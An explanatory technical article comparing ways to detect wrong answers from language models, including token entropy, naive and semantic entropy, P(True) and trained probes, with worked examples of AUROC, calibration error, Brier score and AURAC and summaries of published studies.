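# Detecting wrong answers from language models: entropy, P(True) and trained probes compared

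## What an uncertainty score does and how it is judged

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers often cannot tell them apart. An uncertainty score is a number given to each answer to rank answers from most to least likely to be wrong. Researchers often use one of three methods to get this score: measuring the entropy of the model's output, asking the model for the probability that its answer is true, or training a small classifier on graded answers.

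A model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. The software can take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer on every run, and at 1 the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged. With random draws, a model can give several different answers to the same question, and some uncertainty scores depend on this variation.

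A language model passes text through a stack of layers before it outputs probabilities for the next token. At each token position, each layer computes a vector, commonly of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Each hidden state is identified by its layer and token position, such as layer 20 at the last token of the answer. The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Hidden states from earlier layers may hold information that never appears in the wording, and a classifier can take them directly as input.

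The operator of a system can set a threshold on the score. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain that a classifier gives an answer if its confidence reaches the threshold and withholds it otherwise. The share of questions it still answers is the coverage, and the share of errors among those answers is the selective risk. A confidence score is the reverse of an uncertainty score, so a high value means the answer is probably right. Entropy measures uncertainty, so it needs a minus sign before it is compared with the other scores.

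Suppose a system scores its confidence in five answers. The three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the system gives out three answers, two of them right, and withholds one correct answer and one wrong one. With a threshold of 0.7, both answers it gives out are right, but coverage drops from three in five to two in five. When the system withholds an answer, it can still warn the user or back the model up with a search, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) points out that coverage drives the running cost, since each rejected case may go to a bigger model or a human expert.

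Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible outputs. It is near zero when one output has almost all the probability and high when many outputs are about equally likely. Token entropy applies this measure to each next token within one answer, while naive entropy applies it to several whole answers the model samples for the same question.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues computed P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by giving the model a question and a proposed answer and asking whether the answer was true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True".

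A correctness probe is a small classifier, trained on graded answers, that uses hidden states or other internal signals to predict whether an answer is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a related trained prediction made from the question alone, before the model answers.

Much of the literature uses these three methods as baselines for evaluating a new one, often semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with naive entropy, P(True) and a hidden-state classifier they call embedding regression. They had to omit naive entropy and the classifier for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not expose token probabilities or hidden states at the time.

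### Confabulations and repeated errors

How a wrong answer arises determines which scores might catch it. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though its instructions are identical. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post that the Oxford research group OATML published alongside the paper, suggests testing for confabulation by asking again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

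Other errors recur when the question is asked again. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data, for example, tends to repeat it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines such errors formally. The study took the model's greedy answer, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and used a language-inference model to check whether all 16 meant the same. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if they did, and as an inconsistent one if even a single sample differed. The inconsistent errors therefore range from pure guesses to wrong answers that the model repeated in all but one sample.

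Self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, appear to matter more as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models tested on trivia and science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and whether the pattern holds for today's strongest systems is an open question.

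Entropy over several samples can catch a confabulation because the samples disagree. It cannot detect a consistent error, because 15 samples that agree on a falsehood look the same as 15 that agree on the truth. Naive entropy may still pick up differences in wording, but these are a poor guide to whether the shared content is true. Token entropy probably has much the same limitation, since a model that keeps repeating an answer usually gives its tokens high probability.

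P(True) could in principle catch both kinds of error. Judging an answer is a separate computation from producing it, and Kadavath and colleagues appeal to the intuition that verification is often easier than generation. But the same network produces and judges the answer, so a falsehood it has learned firmly enough to repeat 15 times may well get a high P(True) too.

A probe could also catch both, for a different reason. It is trained to detect whatever activation pattern accompanies wrong answers, and that pattern need not reflect uncertainty. To catch repeated falsehoods, the probe needs graded examples of them, and the hidden states behind them must differ from those behind known facts. Tan and colleagues found that every detector they tried, including probes, was weaker on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

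### Ranking and calibration

A score can serve two separate purposes: ranking right answers above wrong ones, and estimating how likely each answer is to be right.

The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of correct answers that a threshold lets through against the share of wrong ones, for every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. It can be computed by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one, giving a pair 1 point if the correct answer has the higher confidence and half a point for a tie, and dividing the total by the number of pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer has a higher confidence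 than every wrong one.

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both wrong ones, so four pairs are ordered correctly. The correct answer at 0.4 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds a fifth. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Now halve every score. The correct answers have 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2, the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.15, and the same five pairs come out the right way round, so the AUROC is still 5/6. This holds generally: *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) sets out the short proof that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves the AUROC alone. (A rescaling that merges different scores can change it, because it creates ties.)

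Halving the scores nonetheless worsens their calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and the observed share of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The original five scores averaged 0.6, and three of the five answers were correct. After halving, the average is 0.3, but three of the five answers are still correct. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 now withholds every answer, but lowering it to 0.25 restores the old behaviour exactly.

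Bad calibration is therefore easier to fix than bad ordering. Given some graded answers, one can fit an increasing curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy, but this can't fix a bad order because an increasing curve preserves it. Entropy needs this kind of conversion before its calibration can be judged, because it is not a probability and can exceed 1.

### Summary measures and the base rate

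Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on miscalibration. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds the answers scored 0.3 and 0.4. Their average score is 0.35 and their accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.15. The upper bin has an average score of 0.77 and an accuracy of two thirds, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers in each bin, which is 0.12. ECE is low when the average score in each bin is close to the bin's accuracy, whether or not the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

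That last point is a serious weakness. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) studied an older kind of question-answering system that looks up passages and extracts an answer. On a dataset where it got about a quarter of the questions right, a standard recalibration cut its ECE from 0.41 to 0.125 by moving every confidence into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. Their own alternative measure, which averages the error on correct answers and the error on wrong ones with equal weight, barely changed, from 0.457 to 0.455.

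ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning underestimates the true error and shows that the estimate rises with the number of bins. For the five answers, ECE is 0 with one bin, 0.12 with two and 0.36 with ten. The small sample inflates the last figure, because a bin with one answer is either all right or all wrong. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so comparing figures from different papers takes some care.

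The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between the uncertainty score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Better ranking and better calibration both lower it, so it is hard to tell from the number alone which has improved. Scoring every answer 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score can also be low because nearly all the answers share one outcome, as Kadavath and colleagues noted for programming problems that their small models almost always failed.

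The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) is closer to what a user would notice. Farquhar and colleagues define rejection accuracy at X% as the model's accuracy on the X% of questions with the most confident scores, and AURAC as the area under that curve across all values of X. Keeping the top one, two, three, four and five of the example answers gives accuracies of 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5, which average 0.80. AURAC is higher when the model makes fewer errors and when the score ranks those errors last.

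The table sets the original five scores beside the halved ones and beside a score that gives every answer 0.6.

| Measure | Original scores | Halved scores | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AURAC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60, on average |

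The constant score has the best ECE, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also has a better Brier score than the halved scores, which put five out of six pairs in the right order.

The 0.60 in the bottom corner is the base rate, the share of the model's answers to a set of questions that are correct. A score that carries no information leaves accuracy at the base rate wherever the cut-off falls, so its expected AURAC equals the base rate. If a model is right 90% of the time, random scores get an AURAC of about 0.90. A model that makes any errors cannot reach 1, which OATML gives as the best possible value, because its accuracy at full coverage is only the base rate. For a large set of questions with base rate a, a perfect ranking has an AURAC of a × (1 − ln a). At a base rate of 30% that is 0.66, well below the 0.90 that random scores get on the model that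 is right 90% of the time.

A change in the base rate alone does not affect AUROC, because AUROC always compares one correct answer with one wrong one, however many there are of each. If each wrong answer in the example occurred three times, the base rate would fall from 3/5 to 1/3 and the AURAC from 0.80 to 0.58, but the AUROC would be 15/18, still 5/6. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) also found no change in AUROC in a simulation that varied the share of positives but kept the distribution of scores within each class the same. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting language models' errors, recommends AUROC for comparisons across different ratios of right to wrong answers.

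There is a case on the other side. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* prefers the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is AURAC with errors counted in place of correct answers, when the underlying models differ, because the operator cares about the whole system. Traub and colleagues agree that AUROC ignores how good the model is, but object that this area gives too much weight to a few confident errors. In a set of five answers, a wrong one costs 0.46 of AURAC if it ranks first and 0.04 if it ranks last. They propose a related area in which the two influences are explicit:

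(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

This is half the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The chance that both are wrong depends only on the share of answers that are wrong, so it remains even when the ranking is perfect.

Detectors that score the same answers from the same model share the same base rate, so it cannot explain a difference in their AURAC. The base rate can differ between subjects, however, and a lower AURAC in law than in trivia may mean only that the model answers a smaller share of law questions correctly. A lower AUROC means that the score separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

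## Computing entropy from token probabilities

Every entropy score starts from the model's next-token probabilities. Write x for the question and s₁, s₂, … for the tokens of the answer s. The entropy of the next-token distribution at position t is

Hₜ = −Σ P(v | x, s₍<t₎) × ln P(v | x, s₍<t₎)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and s₍<t₎ stands for the tokens already written. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 between two tokens gives 0.33 nats, an even split gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and k equally likely tokens give ln k.

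An answer of N tokens has N of these entropies. Token entropy combines them by taking either the mean or the maximum:

mean token entropy = (1/N) × Σ Hₜ

maximum token entropy = the largest Hₜ

Suppose the four tokens of a short answer have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.40 and the maximum is 1.2. If the model adds eight routine tokens at 0.1 each without changing the content, the mean falls to 0.20 but the maximum stays at 1.2. Averaging therefore dilutes the signal from a single uncertain name or date. The maximum preserves that signal, but it depends entirely on one token, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a high-entropy token. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, scored individual claims in generated biographies. In their preliminary tests, the maximum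 did noticeably better than the mean.

Entropy takes in all the tokens the model could have written. The sequence log-probability uses only the ones it did write:

ln P(s | x) = Σ ln P(sₜ | x, s₍<t₎)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02. Each further token multiplies the joint probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers end up with low probabilities even when the model gave every token a high probability. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, N, which gives −0.34 here. The exponential of −0.34 is 0.71, the geometric mean of the three token probabilities. Perplexity reverses the sign before taking the exponential, which gives 1.41, so it ranks answers the same way.

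### Sampling whole answers

The entropy over whole answers has the same form as the entropy over tokens, but its sum runs over every string the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because a vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L strings of length L. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, estimated it from samples for machine translation and speech recognition. Entropy is the average of −ln P(s | x) over answers drawn from the model, so one can draw M answers and average over those. With length normalisation, this is naive entropy:

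naive entropy = −(1/M) × Σ (1/Nₘ) × ln P(sₘ | x)

Here sₘ is the m-th sampled answer and Nₘ is its length. The formula needs no extra weights because likely answers appear more often among the samples.

Malinin and Gales also give an estimate that averages the token entropies along each sampled answer, then averages over the answers. It uses the whole distribution at every position, so it may be steadier with few samples than naive entropy, which depends more on which answers were sampled. With a single sample, the estimate is the mean token entropy, which can therefore stand in for entropy over whole answers and takes less compute than drawing several samples. However, researchers often compute token entropy on a greedy answer, which is not a random draw.

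Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, varying only the random seed. They used top-K sampling with K = 50, which keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Both settings stop the model from derailing an answer by picking a very unlikely token. The team graded an eleventh answer, sampled at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt. Because the entropy measures variation only among the other ten, it can be low even when the graded answer disagrees with them, though this should be rare.

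Choosing a sampling temperature involves a trade-off, because near zero the sampled answers are all the same, while at high temperatures the model makes mistakes it would otherwise avoid. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) reported its best results on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5. The 2024 study used 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference.

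### Telling the entropies apart

Authors use "entropy" for several of these quantities. Kuhn and colleagues test "predictive entropy" with and without length normalisation as separate baselines, while the naive entropy of Farquhar and colleagues is always length-normalised. The quickest way to identify a score is to check what its formula sums over, how many answers it needs and whether it divides by length.

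| Score | What the formula sums over | Answers needed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The vocabulary, at each position | One | Mean token entropy, maximum entropy |
| Sequence log-probability | The tokens of the answer | One | Log-likelihood |
| Length-normalised log-probability | The tokens of the answer, divided by length | One | Average log-likelihood, perplexity |
| Entropy over whole answers | Sampled answers | Several | Predictive entropy |
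| Naive entropy | Sampled answers, each divided by length | Several | Normalised entropy, length-normalised predictive entropy |

In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) tested four of these scores on the same 15 pairs of model and dataset. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the score.

"Predictive entropy" can mean two different calculations. One averages −ln p over the generated answers, where p is the probability of each string. Nguyen and colleagues instead add up −p × ln p over those answers. The two agree if the sum covers every possible string, but ten answers may cover very little of the probability. If the model gives ten different answers with a probability of 0.001 each, the average is 6.9 nats, which is rightly high, but the sum is only 0.07. If the model instead returns a single string with a probability of 0.5 every time, the average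 is 0.69 and the sum, counting the string once, is 0.35. The sum therefore ranks the second case as more uncertain, even though the model gives its answer a much higher probability. Anyone reproducing a baseline needs to know which formula it used.

### Semantic entropy

All these scores treat two wordings of the same fact as different outputs. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

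Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be too. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with a small language-inference model and checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases. It was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers. The procedure compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

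Each group then gets a probability. The standard version adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in the group and divides by the total for all groups. The discrete version uses the group's share of the samples, so it needs only the text of the answers. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) × ln P(Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the i-th group.

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" five times:

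- Mary Shelley.
- It was Mary Shelley.
- Mary Shelley wrote it.
- The author was Mary Shelley.
- Bram Stoker.

Give each string a probability of 0.2. The entropy over strings is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, the highest possible for five outputs and the same as for five different authors. Grouping leaves two meanings with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy over meanings is

−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats

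The entropy over strings is 1.11 nats higher than the semantic entropy because it also includes uncertainty about wording. The model names Shelley with probability 0.8 and has four equally likely ways to do so, which contributes 0.8 × ln 4 ≈ 1.11 nats. If all five answers named Shelley, the semantic entropy would be 0, but the entropy over strings would still be 1.61 nats.

The name "semantic entropy" also covers more than one formula. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues estimated it by averaging −ln P(Cᵢ) over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For two groups with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives 0.92 nats, while weighting each group by its probability gives 0.50. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) call the two 2024 versions "rescaled" and "histogram" semantic entropy to distinguish them from the quantity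 they estimate. They also consider ten samples per question too many for many uses. Their estimator combines the group counts with the string probabilities, and it reached the same detection quality with 59% of the samples.

### Wording and length

Naive entropy can be high for a correct answer when the model words it differently each time, particularly in full sentences. Semantic entropy was designed to fix this problem. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. It said "industrial" every time but built the sentence differently, so naive entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

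Token entropy has the same problem within a single answer. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty at a given word: which kind of claim comes next (a graduation year or a field of study), which word expresses it ("art" or "painting"), and what the fact is ("painting" or "sculpture"). Only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the answer is true, but token entropy combines all three. Their alternative swaps the model's other likely words into the sentence and uses a language-inference model to sort them into words that keep the meaning, words that contradict it, and words that do neither. It then divides the probability of the first group by the combined probability of the first two. If "painting" has a probability of 0.4, "art" 0.2, "sculpture" 0.2 and words that start a different kind of claim 0.2, the result is (0.4 + 0.2) ÷ (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.75.

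Answer length distorts any score built on joint probabilities. At the same probability of 0.9 per token, a 5-token answer has a negative log-probability of 0.53 and a 50-token answer has one of 5.27. Checking whether the score rises with length among correct answers can reveal this distortion.

Length normalisation gives both answers 0.105, but it assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain on average than shorter ones. Farquhar and colleagues, who use it throughout, acknowledge that it has "little theoretical justification" in the literature, despite some success in practice. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it an ad-hoc solution.

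However, a length-normalised probability is no longer the probability with which the model produces the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out. Suppose two samples have different meanings. One is a single token with a probability of 0.5, and the other is five tokens with a joint probability of 0.01, so the short answer is 50 times as likely. Normalisation turns 0.01 into 0.40, and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.56 and 0.44. The semantic entropy is then 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two groups, whereas the raw probabilities would give 0.10 after the same rescaling.

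Whether length normalisation helps depends on the task. Kuhn and colleagues found a large effect on a dataset whose reference answers vary in length, but none on trivia questions, whose reference answers are a word or a short phrase. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that normalisation made both log-likelihood and its own score worse at spotting wrong solutions. Solution length alone was a competitive signal on these sets, perhaps because models write more on problems they have trouble solving. According to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), normalisation can also introduce a new bias. Computing both the normalised and unnormalised scores is sensible, with answer length as a third baseline.

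### Repeated errors and over-fine groups

Grouping by meaning does not help with errors that the model repeats in every sample, since their semantic entropy is 0. Tan and colleagues tested this by making such errors the only wrong answers in the set. Semantic entropy then had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples and so have higher entropy than the repeated errors. A score based on token probabilities did little better on the repeated errors, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63.

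One can see how common the problem is in a new setting by grading the answers whose semantic entropy is 0 and counting the wrong ones.

Grouping can also go wrong by splitting one acceptable answer into several. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the reference answer is 1998. Of the three samples they print, one gives only the year and two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the test puts them in separate groups. Calculated from the group counts, the semantic entropy of these three samples is 0.64 nats, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Naive entropy did not flag it, because the sentences are nearly identical. The error can be recognized by a correct answer with a high score whose groups differ only in detail.

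A looser rule would merge the two. For claims in biographies, the same study counted answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But "1998" then matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other. The procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, so all three end up in one group if "1998" comes first, but not if a full date does. How fine the groups should be depends on the question, since the day matters if the user asked for it.

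### Distributions sharpened by post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text, producing a base model, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This post-training can sharpen the output distribution. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes sharpening as concentrating probability on outputs that were already plausible under the model. Formally, sharpening raises each probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 between two meanings becomes 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.45 nats.

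Sharpening lowers entropy and also makes estimates from a few samples less informative, which can change how questions rank. If two answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, ten samples all agree about 0.6% of the time before sharpening and about 16% of the time after it. Whenever they all agree, the estimated semantic entropy is 0, and the question looks the same as one the model always answers the same way.

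In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, measured how often all the sampled answers to a question fall into a single group. With ten samples per question, this happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. In a larger run on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the share was 40%, and raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered it only to 38%. On the affected questions, sampling-based scores had an AUROC of 0.5, because every answer got the same score, while token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60. These shares depend on the grouping method, which compared overlapping word pairs. Grouping by embedding similarity instead raised the 40% to 79%.

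The size of the effect also varies between models. Liu found single groups on 5.5% of questions with a small Llama model and 1.0% with a Mistral model. Liu also compared successive training stages in another model family, where mean token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after training on example answers, and to 0.776 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

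Sharpening also harms calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the most common meaning. This confidence was well calibrated in base models. They argue that pre-training encourages this, because a model that was 70% confident but only 60% accurate could improve its predictions by shifting some probability away from its top answer. Both reinforcement learning for instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning before answering broke this calibration.

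Agreement between samples may also depend on how the user phrased the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive to paraphrases of the prompt than the base version. Ten samples from one phrasing can agree on an answer that would change under another phrasing, so sampling over several phrasings may capture some of the variation that a single phrasing misses.

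Entropy can still be useful on post-trained models. In question-answering tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones well on chat and instruction-tuned models. But those models date from 2023, and post-training has changed a great deal since, so the share of questions whose sampled answers all fall into a single group is worth measuring again for each new model.

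## Asking the model whether its answer is true

Entropy measures how much a model's output varies. P(True) instead has the model judge one particular answer.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their models gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing among lettered options in multiple-choice tests, but such tests only require comparing the options. To see whether the models could judge an option by itself, the team replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. The team then got better results by presenting one option at a time, either the correct one or a random wrong one, and asking whether it was true. On this task, the largest model's probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

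Scoring an answer that the model wrote itself takes four steps:

1. Sample an answer to the question.
2. Write a new prompt that repeats the question, presents the sample as the "proposed answer", asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and stops where the letter should come.
3. Read the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)".
4. Divide the probability of (A) by the sum of the two:

P(True) = P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

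If the model gives 0.42 to (A) True and 0.18 to (B) False, P(True) is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. The remaining 0.40 belongs to continuations that are neither option. Dividing by the two options' combined probability can change how answers rank. A second answer with 0.50 on (A) and 0.40 on (B) has a higher raw probability of "True" but a P(True) of only 0.56. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) normalise this way in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, while Farquhar and colleagues describe the score simply as the probability of the "True" option. Reproducing a result therefore requires knowing which version it used.

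P(True) is calculated from the model's probabilities for a single token, so it can take any value between 0 and 1, but it requires access to those probabilities. A model can also state its confidence in text, such as "90%" or "very high", which any chat interface can return. However, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that models mostly repeat a few high values when they do this.

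### Sampled answers and graded examples

In the 2022 study, zero-shot P(True), where the prompt contains no examples, was poorly calibrated and typically lay close to 0.5. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well. For instance, answers scored 0.55 might be right 80% of the time, and answers scored 0.48 only 30% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues improved on this by showing the model five of its own answers, sampled at temperature 1, before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and the model then has to judge whether James Monroe is correct.

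This helped on all the short-answer tasks, which were trivia, arithmetic and filling in a missing word in a passage. It helped less with Python functions and worked solutions to mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a repeated name is easy to spot in a list, while two correct programs may have few lines in common.

The list also shows how consistent the model's answers are, so this version overlaps with entropy. It may therefore share entropy's weakness on repeated errors, because a wrong answer that appears five times in the list looks well supported.

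The other addition was a set of 20 graded examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. Kadavath and colleagues report that adding more examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. Combining the examples with the sampled answers gave the best Brier scores. On code and mathematics, however, a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples was better than the 20 graded ones at selecting a more accurate subset of answers, possibly because the answers are long. The team used the first fixed prompt they tried, without optimising it.

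The 20-example version is partly supervised, because someone has to know the right answers to grade the examples. Only the zero-shot version works without any labels. Farquhar and colleagues call the 20-example version supervised "in-context", because the labels are in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. It needs far fewer labels than the hidden-state classifier in their study, which had 400 training questions per dataset. But the examples usually come from the same source as the test questions, and Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test set.

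The Oxford team used both additions. Their prompt listed all the sampled answers, then gave the most probable answer and asked whether it was true or false. Up to 20 training examples in the same format preceded this, each with its own list of samples. If each example has ten samples and one proposed answer, at the study's average of 96 characters per answer, the answers in 20 examples total about 21,000 characters, or between 5,000 and 7,000 tokens at three or four characters per token. When the prompt exceeded the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once, the team used fewer examples. P(True) may therefore have had fewer examples on datasets with long questions.

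The researchers had no token probabilities for GPT-4, so they asked it for a "yes" or "no" ten times at temperature 1 and took the share of "yes" responses. This estimate is unbiased, but it can take only 11 values, which creates ties, and its standard error is about 0.14 when the true probability of "yes" is 0.70.

### Correcting calibration with a temperature

Kadavath and colleagues ran most of their tests on base models, but they also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards responses that people prefer. The RLHF model's probabilities on multiple-choice tests looked badly miscalibrated. The team attributed this to reinforcement learning sharpening the probability distributions. Softening them with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

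For two options, this temperature correction divides the log-odds by T:

ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = (1/T) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A P(True) of 0.70 has log-odds of ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 0.85. Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 gives 0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.86. A temperature below 1 instead spreads out scores that cluster around 50%, such as the zero-shot scores.

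Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It also never moves a score across 0.5, so if answers scored 0.70 are right only 40% of the time, no positive temperature can bring the score down to 0.40. Platt scaling, which Xia and colleagues apply to the probability of the answer's text, can correct this bias because it fits a shift as well as a scale. For example, subtracting 1.25 from the log-odds turns 0.70 into 0.40.

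A temperature that works on one task may be wrong for another. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a system that gathers information through dialogue before answering, fitted temperatures for several models on two tasks. The temperatures were all above 1 on one task, where the models were overconfident, and all below 1 on the other, where they were underconfident. They applied to the system's beliefs about the answer, not to P(True), but they are a reason to doubt that 2.5 would suit every model and subject.

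### Current instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Post-training still harms the calibration of P(True). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They asked for P(True) on each of the four options in turn, so a quarter of the proposed answers were correct. They ran the instruction-tuned models both with a plain text prompt and with the chat template, the format that separates the user's messages from the assistant's replies. The table gives the ECE of P(True), where lower is better.

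| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

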